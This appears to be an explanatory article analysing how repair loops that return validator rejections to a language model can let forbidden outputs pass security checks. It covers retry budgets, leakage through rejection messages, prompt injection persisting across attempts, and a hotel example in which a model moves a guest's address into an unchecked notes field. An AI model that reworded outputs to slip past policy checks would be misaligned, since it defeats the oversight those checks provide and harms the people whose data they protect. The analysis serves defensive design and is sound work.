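# Whether iterative repair loops let language models get around output validation and security checks

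## What is a repair loop, and what do its checks protect?

In a repair loop, a language model generates an output and a validator, which may be a program, a set of rules or a second model, accepts or rejects it. The loop returns any failure to the model and asks for a new version, until an output passes or the attempts run out. Developers use repair loops when the model's text goes to other software, such as a booking system, a database or a compiler. Most validators look for ordinary errors of form or function, which the user also wants fixed. Others enforce a policy, the rules on which outputs or actions the application permits, and for whom. A rejection for breaking the policy is a security rejection, and returning it to the model may give someone several informed tries at getting a forbidden output accepted.

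For example, a guest asks a hotel's booking assistant for a room on 3 March, and the model enters the arrival date as "March 3rd" when the booking system needs 2027-03-03. The validator rejects the record with an error message that identifies the date field. Without the guest noticing, the program sends that message to the model, the model rewrites the date, and the validator accepts the second version.

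Now the guest finds a scarf in the wardrobe and asks the assistant to have it delivered to whoever had the room last week. The model fills the delivery field with that customer's home address, which the guest would see on the confirmation. The validator rejects the field because guests may not see each other's addresses. If the program asks for a corrected version, as it did with the date, the model could pass the check in two ways. It could send the scarf to the front desk, which would be an authorised alternative, meaning a different output that serves the request and that the policy permits. It could also move the address into the free-text notes, which this validator does not check.

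### The loop, step by step

1. The program sends the model a request, usually with a description of the output it needs.
2. The model returns a candidate.
3. The validator checks the candidate. If the candidate passes, the program uses it and the loop ends.
4. If the candidate fails, the program writes a rejection message: text about the failed check that the model, and possibly the user or an attacker, can read.
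5. The model generates a new candidate with that message in front of it, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The loop stops when it has used up its attempt budget, the largest number of tries allowed.

Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms*, part of the documentation for a Python library that extracts structured data from model output, describes the same cycle. The library captures the errors, formats them as feedback, adds the feedback to the prompt and asks the model again. Spring AI's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction*, written for Java developers, stresses that the model makes its second attempt with the specific error in its prompt. Including the error is meant to help the model fix problems such as a wrong date format, and it distinguishes a repair loop from simply running the model again.

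Step 3 uses several kinds of checks. A parsing check tests whether the program can read the text at all, for instance as JSON, a common format for structured data. A schema check compares the parsed data with a list of required fields, types and allowed values. An execution check runs the output, which can mean compiling the code, running the tests or looking up the customer. A policy check tests whether the rules allow this output for this person.

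In code, a policy check can look just like any other check. Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* first shows a rule that a name must contain a space, then a rule against saying "objectionable things", which a second model enforces. Both raise the same validation error, and the same retry setting covers both. *Use on_fail actions*, from Guardrails AI, which makes a library of output checks, demonstrates its repair loop on a detector of personal data. The prompt asks for a made-up person and email address, the detector flags the output, and after one more request the model returns placeholders instead. The person was fictional and the repair worked, but the loop had sent the model the error from a check meant to keep personal data from getting out, and let it try again.

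### What the libraries do by default

Libraries word their rejection messages similarly. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, the agent framework Pydantic AI lists the validation errors and appends "Fix the errors and try again." Instructor's message opens with "Please correct the function call; errors encountered". According to its *Structured output* documentation, the widely used framework LangChain catches every structured-output error by default and retries with a message that ends "Please fix your mistakes." In the documentation's example, a model extracts a rating from a review reading "Amazing product, 10/10!" The schema allows ratings from 1 to 5, so the validator rejects the 10, the message gives the upper limit, and the model returns a 5.

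All of this text is written on the assumption that the rejected output was a mistake and that the model should produce a better version of it.

The libraries differ more in what triggers a retry and how many retries they allow. Guardrails AI lets the developer choose an action for each validator, and its *Guards* gives the limits that apply when that action is to ask the model again.

| Library | What starts another attempt | Default retries | When they run out |
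|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | Invalid tool arguments or final output, a call to a tool that does not exist, a tool timeout, or a developer's own check that requests a retry | 1 | The run ends with an error |
| Instructor | Parsing and validation errors | 0 in its options table; its examples set 2 or 3 | An error that carries the failed attempts |
| Guardrails AI | A validator that the developer has set to "reask" | 1 | A result marked as failed, whose output may be invalid |

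Spring AI allows up to three attempts. These budgets are small, but a budget does not always cap the total number of attempts. Pydantic AI counts failures separately for each tool (a function that the model can call) and clears the count whenever that tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times in one run with a budget of 1. A call to an invented tool name gets its own budget. Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* warns that a developer who wraps the whole call in a second retry rule starts a new budget each time the outer rule fires. The extra attempts matter little when the validator is checking a date, but after a security rejection, each additional candidate it judges is another chance of a false acceptance, in which it lets a forbidden output through.

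Some designs keep protective checks out of the loop. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes guardrails that stop a run and sensitive actions that wait for a person's approval. When one of these guardrails trips, OpenAI's software development kit throws an error instead of asking the model again. In Pydantic AI, most exceptions that a tool raises also end the run, and only particular ones become a message to the model. In one Pydantic example, the run ends with an error when a provider's safety filter blocks a reply. The developer therefore decides whether a security rejection enters the loop, but may not realise this when putting a policy rule in an ordinary validator.

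### When the attempts run out

A loop that reaches its limit can release the last version, return an error, refuse, or pass the case to a person. Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, from a course on building applications with language models, recommends deciding this in advance and treating different failures differently. One fallback it suggests is returning the model's raw text when the structured version fails. That is sensible when the fault is a missing bracket, but in the scarf example it would print the address.

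By default, a failed check in Guardrails AI only produces a log entry, and the program gets the output unchanged. Even with the repair loop switched on, a run that uses up its retries returns a result with a "passed" flag set to false, which the application has to read. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists stricter actions. One returns nothing, for output that is unsafe to release, and another raises an exception, which is recommended as applications grow more complex. Both can make an application fail closed, that is, release nothing when a check fails, breaks or runs out of attempts. OpenAI likewise advises that in cybersecurity work, an action should not go ahead if its review times out.

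### Why developers use repair loops

Models get the format wrong often enough that a program without a repair loop would keep breaking. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-stage question-answering pipeline. Each stage had its own schema, written in Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. When a stage failed, the model could retry up to three times with the error attached. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% passed. With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the extreme case. It wrapped its JSON in the backticks used to format code in chat, and none of its 475 first attempts passed, but 451 of those stages passed after retries.

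Constrained decoding prevents many such failures by removing rule-breaking tokens from the choices before the model picks one. Verma argues that a loop is still needed because the decoder cannot enforce some rules, such as agreement between two fields.

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional round of repair helps. They tested four existing programming tools with repair loops, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat-style baseline. They ran each with three inexpensive models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-4o-mini) on code generation, test generation or translation between programming languages, and counted completed tasks after each of up to ten repairs. The figures below give the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step.

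| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, test generation | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| INTERVENOR, code generation | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CASCADE, test generation | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, code generation | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests left out of the first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
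| LDB, code translation | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the gain comes within the first three or four repairs, and there is almost none after the seventh. The percentages are relative, so a tool that starts low shows a very large first gain. The study did not repeat every run, and stronger models might need fewer rounds. Still, each tool's curves had much the same shape whichever model it used, so Kiecker and colleagues concluded that the design of the loop and its feedback matters more than the model.

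The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows are the most relevant to security. They differ mainly in whether the first prompt includes the tests that the code must pass. Without the tests, the model fails most tasks at first, but one round of test results raises the number it completes nearly tenfold. Those results supplied the requirements that the prompt had left out. A policy check that gives reasons for its refusals could reveal its rules in the same way, though this experiment had no forbidden outputs and no validator to block them.

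"Completed" also means only that the output passed the checks. In a worked example from Cohere's *Validating Outputs*, a model reads a doctor's note about a rash and enters the affected area as "Face & Head". The schema allows only one of four body parts, so the validator rejects the entry and the model changes it to "Face". The record is now valid but omits the head. The loop stops at the first output the validator accepts, so it doesn't fix any difference between what the validator tests and what its author meant it to test.

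### Rejection messages that miss the fault

The feedback does not always report every error. Verma found that 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study reported only a parse error, although the data inside the backticks also broke the schema, usually because a field was too long. The parser had failed first, so the length check never ran. After removing the backticks, the model got the length error on a later attempt, with fewer retries left to fix it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of retries on 24 stages, each time because of a length limit, and in 23 of them it had received the length error only once. Verma did not test whether reporting that error earlier would have helped.

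A policy check that runs after a parser is in the same position as the length limit. If the scarf record arrives as broken JSON with the address in it, the first error message is about the JSON, so the model repairs the JSON and leaves the address in. The policy check first runs on the record after the JSON has been repaired. But that repair uses part of the retry budget, so the model has fewer attempts left to revise its output in response to a security rejection.

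An accurate error message does not always help a model correct its output. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on interactive search tasks. When a model produced an invalid query, the program first had it try again without mentioning the error, up to 20 times per episode, and then explained the error, up to five more times. The silent retries worked better because models that saw their error often persisted with the same query. Even a loop that hides its reasons for rejecting an output therefore gives the model more chances to pass the check.

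### Who pushes against the check

Everyone involved wants the check to pass for the right reason when the error is an ordinary one, but after a security rejection, three parties may push for it to pass for the wrong reason.

The user may want the forbidden result. A guest looking for an ex-partner's address can read the refusal, reword the request and start again with a new set of attempts, because the limits in these libraries apply per call or run, not per person.

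An attacker may be a third party who uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or the "special requests" box on someone else's reservation. The attacker usually cannot see the rejection message but does not need to, because the planted text stays in the model's context for every attempt, next to the explanation of why the last one failed.

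There may be no adversary, only a model attempting to complete a task. The guest with the scarf means well. The model has a request, a delivery field to fill and an instruction to fix the error and try again. If the schema requires an address and has no place for a refusal, declining would follow the policy but fail the schema, and the notes field is still open.

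## How can repeated rejections end in a forbidden output being accepted?

A repair loop can end in a false acceptance in two ways. Each round gives the model another try, and an imperfect validator will miss some forbidden outputs by chance. The rejection messages can also steer the model towards the outputs that the validator misses. In the scarf example, the model might put the address in the notes on its second try because its outputs vary anyway, or because the message identified the delivery field as the problem. Allowing fewer attempts limits both effects, while making the messages less informative limits only the second.

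### Counting the tries

Let aᵢ be the chance that try i produces a forbidden output and the validator accepts it, given that the validator rejected every earlier try. The chance that try i does not end in a breach is then 1 − aᵢ. Multiplying these together gives the chance of no breach at all, so the chance of a breach within n tries is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

The hotel's numbers here and below are invented. Suppose a guest insists on getting the address, the validator checks only the delivery field, and the model puts the address in the notes instead in 2% of its outputs. Even if that chance stays at 2% on every try, extra tries raise the chance of a breach to 5.9% after three tries and 18.3% after ten.

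Suppose the rejection messages affect where the model writes the address, so that the chance is 2% on the first try, 6% on the second and 12% on the third. Three tries then give 1 − 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.88, or 18.9%, slightly more than ten tries gave at a constant 2%. The validator applies the same checks on every try, but it never checks the notes, and the rejection messages make the model more likely to put the address there.

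If the validator never accepts a forbidden output, every aᵢ is zero and so is the chance of a breach, however many tries there are and however the messages are worded. The hotel's validator can accept one, because it catches every address in the delivery field but not those in the notes, which the policy also covers.

The formula also assumes that the loop continues until a breach occurs or the budget runs out. A real loop stops at the first output that passes, even if that output is permitted. The formula therefore overstates the risk when the model may well produce a permitted output, by an amount that depends on what the requester wants.

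### What the person wants

Suppose a share g of the model's candidates are good, meaning that they serve the request, follow the policy and pass the validator. A share b are forbidden, and each of these passes with chance f. Any others contain ordinary errors and fail. The validator then accepts a share g + bf of all candidates, and the forbidden share of what it accepts is

bf / (g + bf)

For the guest who only wants to return the scarf, if 70% of the candidates send it to the front desk, 30% contain the address and f is 2%, the forbidden share of accepted outputs is 0.006 / 0.706, or 0.85%. A guest who wants the address itself will not settle for the front desk, so g is 0 and every output the validator accepts is forbidden, whether f is 2% or one in a million.

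That 100% does not mean that a breach is certain, since most tries still end in rejection. The chance of a breach within n tries is the forbidden share multiplied by the chance that the validator accepts anything at all:

bf / (g + bf) × [1 − (1 − g − bf)ⁿ]

With f at 2% throughout, this gives:

| Good candidates | Forbidden candidates | Forbidden share of accepted outputs | Breach within 3 tries | Breach within 10 tries |
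|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.85% | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 90% | 15.3% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 66.4% | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 5.9% | 18.3% |

Going from three tries to ten adds almost nothing to the risk in the top row, because the loop has nearly always stopped at a good output by the third try. In the bottom row it triples the risk, even though the validator and its error rate are the same. A developer who tests a loop on cooperative requests will see results like those in the top row, and may reasonably conclude that allowing many tries is harmless.

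Rejections also change the mix of requests still in the loop. Suppose one request in 100 comes from a guest who wants the address, and the other 99 resemble the top row. The validator rejects 98% of the candidates for that guest's request and about 29% of the candidates for the others. After two rejections, roughly one in ten of the remaining requests is for the address. The average aᵢ therefore rises from try to try even if the messages reveal nothing. More false acceptances on later tries in a log do not prove that the messages are steering the model.

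### Earlier results on resampling

Researchers had already studied much of this in cases where outputs are rejected for being wrong rather than forbidden. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often at least one of many independent samples solves a problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the share solved by one model rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. For a small model on competitive programming problems, it rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over 10,000 tries. Outputs that a model almost never produces can therefore appear if it is sampled often enough. In these coding tasks, test suites identified the correct solutions.

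Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the effect of imperfect tests. They used the original tests from two sets of short Python tasks as the validator, then ran a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Resampling cannot reduce the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so the validator's errors limit accuracy no matter how many samples the model draws. For some weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try.

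They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. With the penalty set at 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. They note that the penalty may be far higher in security-sensitive work, where a bug can become a vulnerability that someone exploits.

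The rate of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of tries, although each sample was independent of the last. The easy tasks had left the loop early, and the tasks that remained were those on which the model was more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this. With the values they give for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through their equations gives these chances for each try, assuming the validator rejected all the earlier ones:

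| Try | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

By the third try, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. No error messages are involved, so this change is due entirely to which tasks are left.

Later papers reached similar results in other settings. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derived the same formula for the forbidden share, but for incorrect mathematical solutions that get into training data. *NOVA* (2026) applied similar reasoning to automated discovery, where invalid finds come to outnumber valid ones among those accepted as new valid finds become scarce. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with grading by hand and found that the gap persisted at every sample size tested and was wider on harder problems.

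In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proved the correct-answer version of the formula for n tries given above and tested it on public data from mathematics, science and coding tasks. Iyengar also found that a stronger model's wrong programs were more likely to pass. For Vicuna-7B, an early open model, 1.5% of wrong programs passed, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. This appears at first to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models had more wrong programs among those accepted.

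Both results can be true because they measure different things. Iyengar measured f, the chance that a bad candidate passes. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of bad candidates among the accepted ones, which also depends on how many good ones the model produces. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers that share, but its mistakes are harder to catch, which raises f. When someone requests a forbidden output and the model complies, every candidate is bad, so f is what matters. A stronger model could then be the greater risk if its forbidden outputs, like its wrong programs, are harder to catch, though neither study tested this.

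Adding more checks does not always lower f either. Iyengar took the verdicts of eight language models acting as judges and compared a single random verdict with the majority of nine. On a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single verdict, because many of the wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

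### How much the replies can reveal

None of those studies gave the model a reason for each rejection. A repair loop does, and the number of possible replies limits how much those reasons can help.

Suppose the loop allows three tries and returns only yes or no. It stops at the first yes, so the only possible histories are yes on the first try, yes on the second, yes on the third, or no every time. These four histories carry at most 2 bits of information. If the validator can choose among 20 distinct rejection messages, there are 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 possible histories, which carry at most about 13 bits.

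If the validator's only rejection message is "no", the third try always follows the same two replies. The model could have written its three candidates in advance and submitted them in order, because the replies give it no reason to change the list. If the validator has 20 possible rejection messages, 400 different pairs can come before the third try, and the model can respond to each pair with a different candidate.

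Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a bound that fits this situation. They studied analysts who run a series of tests on the same data, choosing each test based on earlier results. If any choice fixed in advance goes wrong with a small probability of at most p, then a choice made after seeing one of Y possible histories of results goes wrong with probability at most Y × p. Feedback of k bits allows at most 2ᵏ histories, so the bound becomes 2ᵏ × p.

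Suppose the hotel's assistant releases a guest's address to anyone who enters a six-digit staff code. A single guess made in advance has a one in a million chance of being right. If the assistant answers each wrong guess with only a "no", three different guesses have a three in a million chance. If each rejection can instead contain any of 20 messages, the second guess can depend on which of the 20 came back, and the third on which of 400 possible pairs did. The chance that one of the three guesses is right is then at most 1 + 20 + 400, or 421, in a million.

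The messages come close to that limit only if each one narrows down the code as much as possible. Twenty different complaints about the date format would carry just as many bits without helping at all, because bits measure how much the replies could convey, not how useful the content is. The bound also gives no protection where the risk is already substantial. If a fixed candidate has a 2% chance of passing, multiplying by 400 gives a limit above 100%. In the scarf example, one message revealing that the notes go unchecked would be enough to get a forbidden output accepted.

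The bound is most useful for comparing designs. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar count to machine learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions, see a score and submit again. Teams can use the scores to fit their predictions to the particular test data, and the competition host Kaggle tried to prevent this by limiting how often teams could resubmit and how precise the published scores were. Blum and Hardt proposed publishing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so that most submissions reveal almost nothing. They proved that leaderboard error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions under this rule than under the usual method, and the rule resisted manipulation much better when they attacked both. Honest competitors still learn whether they have made real progress, which is the feedback they most need.

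An adaptive attacker, who chooses each query after seeing the last reply, mainly gains speed. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) shows that when a system answers queries about a secret and treats each query separately, a fixed list of queries can eventually extract as much as an adaptive attacker can. The fixed list may need to be longer, by a factor no greater than the number of distinct queries available. With a dozen possible queries, it needs to be at most twelve times as long. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of different outputs, so the limit leaves room for adaptation to save an enormous amount of time.

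Guessing a number between one and a million shows how many attempts more informative feedback can save. If each reply is only "wrong", finding the number takes about half a million guesses on average. If the reply is "too high" or "too low", 20 guesses are enough.

### A precedent in cryptography

Error messages helped attackers read encrypted text long before language models existed. Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) examined a common way of encrypting messages in fixed-size blocks. The sender fills the last block with padding, and the receiver decrypts the message and checks that the padding has the right form. If the form is wrong, many systems reply with an error.

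Vaudenay showed that an attacker who can submit altered messages, and learn only whether the padding was valid, can work out the original text without the key. Recovering an eight-byte block takes about 1,024 replies on average, although the block has about 18 quintillion possible values. A system that gives these replies later became known as a padding oracle.

In this attack, every reply from the padding check was accurate and contained none of the secret text, but the pattern of acceptances and rejections revealed that text. A validator that never accepts a forbidden output can therefore still leak information through its replies.

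Vaudenay's attack needs only yes-or-no replies, which seem almost harmless in the three-try loop above, but the attacker continues after a yes. With up to ten replies, a loop that stops at the first yes can produce only 11 different sequences of replies, while an attacker who can always start again can get 1,024. A user can start again by opening a new conversation after each result, so a limit on each loop doesn't limit the total feedback.

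The systems Vaudenay examined were much harder to attack if they ended the session at the first error. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, treated bad padding as fatal, so a wrong guess usually ended the attacker's session. A version for mobile phones sent a warning and let the session continue, because setting up a new one was demanding for the phones of the time. This saved effort for honest users but also gave attackers the repeated replies they needed. Developers choose repair loops over hard failures for much the same reason, to avoid the work of starting over.

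Staying silent did not completely remove the problem. In another protocol, the receiver discarded the bad message and only logged the error, but Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still detect the lack of a response. He proposed combining encryption with authentication so that the receiver rejects a forged message before checking its padding.

Hiding a repair loop's rejection messages from the hotel guest would keep the guest from learning the rules directly, but the model would still receive the messages and could use them on the guest's behalf.

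### When the simple numbers mislead

The figures of 5.9% and 18.3% rest on the assumption that every try has the same chance of a breach. That assumption can fail, for example, when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, is set to zero. The model then always takes the most likely next token, so an unchanged prompt produces essentially the same output again. If the validator is a fixed program, it will reject that output again, and nine more tries won't raise the chance of a breach. Brown and colleagues sampled at a temperature above zero for this reason. Most repair loops do change the prompt by adding the rejected output and the message, so a developer cannot rely on a temperature of zero to stop the model from varying its answer.

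Even with randomness, tries at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because a single try almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems, and ten tries were often too few.

The same could hold for breaches. Suppose that in 2% of requests the record has a free-text field that the validator ignores and the model always uses to breach the policy, and that the other 98% have no such field. The first try then has a 2% chance of a breach. If that try is rejected, the record has no such field, so a₂ and every later term are zero, and ten tries carry the same 2% risk as one. The formula still holds, since each aᵢ already takes the earlier rejections into account, but the assumption that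 the aᵢ are all equal does not.

Rejection messages can raise or lower the chance that a later try gets a forbidden output accepted. They may point the model towards the gap in the check, point it towards an authorised alternative, or make it repeat itself, as they did in the search tasks in *Failing to Explore*. The invented rise from 2% to 12% illustrates how much steering would matter if it happened, but only experiments can show how often it does. Those experiments have to run the whole loop and record the result of each try separately. A test that stops after the first output would report the same 2% for a request with no second chance, one that reaches 5.9% after three tries, and one that reaches 18.9%.

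## How does repairing a security failure differ from repairing an ordinary error?

When a booking system's validator rejects "March 3rd", the guest, the hotel and the developer all want a date the system can read, and a revised version that passes is almost certainly one. A security rejection differs in four ways. The user may want exactly what the policy forbids, and an output that passes the check may still break the policy. A single false acceptance can do more harm than many repairs do good, and sometimes the system should produce no output at all.

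### When the user wants the violation

People argue when an assistant refuses a request, but not when a booking assistant rejects a date in the wrong format. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models as assistants in an online shop, against simulated customers who want something the shop's policy forbids. In one scenario, a customer returning an item wants the refund on a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the required pre-approval. The simulated customers cannot see the policy but adapt to each refusal. Depending on the scenario, they may plead urgency, claim that another agent already approved the request or demand a manager.

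If the policy allows an alternative, the customer eventually drops the forbidden request and asks for the alternative. The assistant fails the task if it ever makes a forbidden call or if the shop's final records do not match the permitted outcome. An assistant that refuses everything therefore fails whenever the policy allowed an alternative.

The models failed 39% of these tasks on average. Hashemi Rad and colleagues then added, one at a time, two published defences that check each call before it changes any records. When a defence blocks a call, it returns an explanation and a permitted next step, much as a repair loop does. The average failure rate fell only to 31% with one defence and 30% with the other. One defence is a set of fixed rules, which can miss violations that are evident only from the conversation. The other is a language model, and a call goes through if that model's check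 breaks down. The failure rate combines forbidden actions with permitted ones left undone, so we cannot tell from it how many breaches the extra tries caused. Still, an explanation and a suggested alternative were often not enough when the customer kept asking for something else.

### Why passing the check proves less

An ordinary error, such as a date that a booking system can't read, is fixed once the system can read the new date. A security repair can pass its test and still leave a flaw, because the test covers only the cases its author foresaw. Apache InLong, a platform for moving data between systems, once let users delete other people's data sources by changing an identifier in the request. The official patch of April 2023 blocks the reported attack by adding permission checks to the three code paths known to be affected. A fourth path, which deletes every source attached to a given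 group and stream, lacked the same check for three more years. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, found the gap because many model-written patches for the original fault also protected the fourth path.

One benchmark contains 46 real access-control faults in six web applications, including InLong. Each fault allows a request that the application's own policy forbids. A patch counts as correct if it applies to the code, compiles where necessary, blocks the known attack and leaves legitimate use working.

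One part of the study used a repair loop, but only to fix incorrectly formatted patches, an ordinary error that models often make. For example, git, the tool that applies patches, rejected one patch because its header listed 8 old lines and 13 new ones when the patch contained 9 and 16. The loop gave the model git's error message and up to five more attempts, but never the result of the attack test.

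With this feedback, the share of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that applied rose from 42.0% to 96.4%, and its correct repairs rose from 30.4% to 56.5%. On average across eight models, the share of patches that applied rose from 62.5% to 96.1%, and correct repairs rose from 37.7% to 51.2%.

Each model attempted every fault three times, for a total of 138 patches per model. For Opus, the repair loop raised the number of patches that applied by 75, from 58 to 133, and the number of correct repairs by 36, from 42 to 78. By repairing the format, the loop therefore also produced 39 more patches that applied but failed a later test.

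Across the models and set-ups, 810 patches applied and compiled but failed a test of how the application behaved. In 588 cases, the application worked normally but the attack still succeeded, so a developer who ran only the functional tests would have accepted those patches. One patch for the wiki platform XWiki checked whether an account's "disabled" field was set, but XWiki records this status in a field called "active", so the check did nothing. The model had not received the file that defines the field, and git's error messages could not make up for that. When Liu and colleagues combined the format feedback with access to the whole code base, the average rose to 66.0% and Opus reached 75.4%.

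The official, human-written patches had similar problems. Three left the reported attack open, and three broke legitimate use, including one that did both. A patch for OpenEMR, a medical records system, stopped physicians from writing prescriptions until a user reported the problem two months later.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 41 faults in which a language model's own output or actions are part of the attack, for instance because a program runs database queries that the model writes. Twenty combinations of coding agent and model repaired them 25.8% of the time on average. Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of the failures were patches that passed the functional tests but left some version of the attack working.

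ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed HTML from the model's replies without cleaning it, so an attacker could run code in a reader's browser. The agent's patch neutralised HTML in the loop that converts messages for display, and it blocked three versions of the attack. But messages already in their display wrapper skipped the new code, so another version still worked. The official patch cleans every message at the last step before display.

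In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, an attacker could use the database command ATTACH DATABASE to create files. The agent's patch searched the text of each query for dangerous keywords, so it also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". The official patch uses a control built into the database to block the unsafe action, however the query is worded.

Both of the agent's patches look for a forbidden output in a particular form or place. Ma and colleagues did not put either patch inside a repair loop, but in such a loop a model may be able to pass on a second try by changing the output's form without changing what it does. It might pass a code scanner the same way. A check at the point where the database acts on the output or the page displays it is much harder to get around by rewording.

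### The cost of one mistake, and when to stop

The hotel can correct a wrong date the next morning, but it cannot take back an address that a guest has read. In the earlier example of mostly cooperative guests, the validator accepts about 117 good outputs for every leak, however many tries the loop allows. If the harm from one leak outweighs the benefit of 117 good outputs, the loop does more harm than good, even though more than 99% of the accepted outputs are fine.

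An ordinary error can almost always be corrected, but a forbidden request may have no permissible version. *LedgerAgent* (2026), which describes an assistant that keeps a structured record of each customer's case, gives an airline example. The assistant tries to cancel a reservation that does not qualify, and a gate blocks the call and returns the reason. No change to the call would make the cancellation permissible, so the assistant explains the policy. When the customer demands that a supervisor override it, the assistant holds to the policy and ends the conversation. The task counts as a success because the reservation has not changed.

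A standard repair loop would record the same conversation as a failure, and its message to "try again" would be the wrong instruction.

### Should a loop ever retry after a security rejection?

A rule that a loop must never retry after a security rejection is easy to program and denies an attacker extra tries, but it would also prevent permitted actions. The scarf would stay at the hotel, although sending it to the front desk breaks no rule. In the shop scenarios of Hashemi Rad and colleagues, an assistant that ended the conversation at the first blocked call would fail every task in which the customer later asks for something permitted.

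Some systems allow a retry but check more the second time. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes one that tracks which records each piece of data came from. If a planted instruction leads a model to try to disclose the wrong social security number, the system blocks it, replies that only the requested patient's number may appear, and specifies which records to use. The model then writes a database query for the new content, and the system checks the result and its sources before releasing anything. It can be harder to tell whether a new version is an authorised alternative, for example when a model rewrites a query for one person's salary as a query for an average.

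The downside of the simple rule depends on how many rejections have a legitimate remedy. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted such rejections by LeanGuard, a program that sits between a model and its tools and allows or blocks each tool call.

### How LeanGuard checks a call

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to exchange an item. Text planted in a tool's output claims that the customer has already approved the exchange, and instructs the assistant to charge the price difference to a gift card belonging to the attacker. Without a guard, the assistant does so. With LeanGuard, the call goes through these steps:

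1. The program intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and treats everything in it as unproven.
2. It looks up the relevant facts in the shop's database, such as who owns the order and which cards are on the account. It also consults its own log of earlier events.
3. It applies the policy. At least one rule must permit this kind of action, every requirement that applies must hold, no prohibition may apply, and every check must run without an error.
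4. If the call passes, the program logs it before running it, so that a single-use action cannot run twice while its outcome is still unknown. If the call fails, the tool never receives it.

LeanGuard doesn't accept anything the model writes, or any text in a tool's output, as evidence, so the planted claim of approval has no effect. A real confirmation comes from the customer through a separate screen, applies only to the exact action and details shown there, and works once. LeanGuard denies the call because there is no such confirmation and the card is not on the customer's account. The assistant then asks the customer, and a new call passes.

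The rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies them exactly as their logical definition requires. The proof assumes that the database returns correct facts and that every important call goes through the guard. It does not show that the rules cover everything in the shop's written policy.

### Which denials a new try can fix

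Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model did every task once without a guard, once with bare denials, which indicated only that the call had not run, and once with explained denials, which listed the failed rules and gave a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

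They sorted the calls that LeanGuard stopped into five categories. A call can belong to more than one.

| Category | Example | Calls stopped | What a new try can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | Using a tool that only the customer's phone has | 551 | Use one of the assistant's own tools |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has departed | 157 | Nothing for that flight, though another bill or order may qualify in similar cases |
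| Wrong order | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 | Pass after the missing step, unless the action is allowed only once and has already happened |
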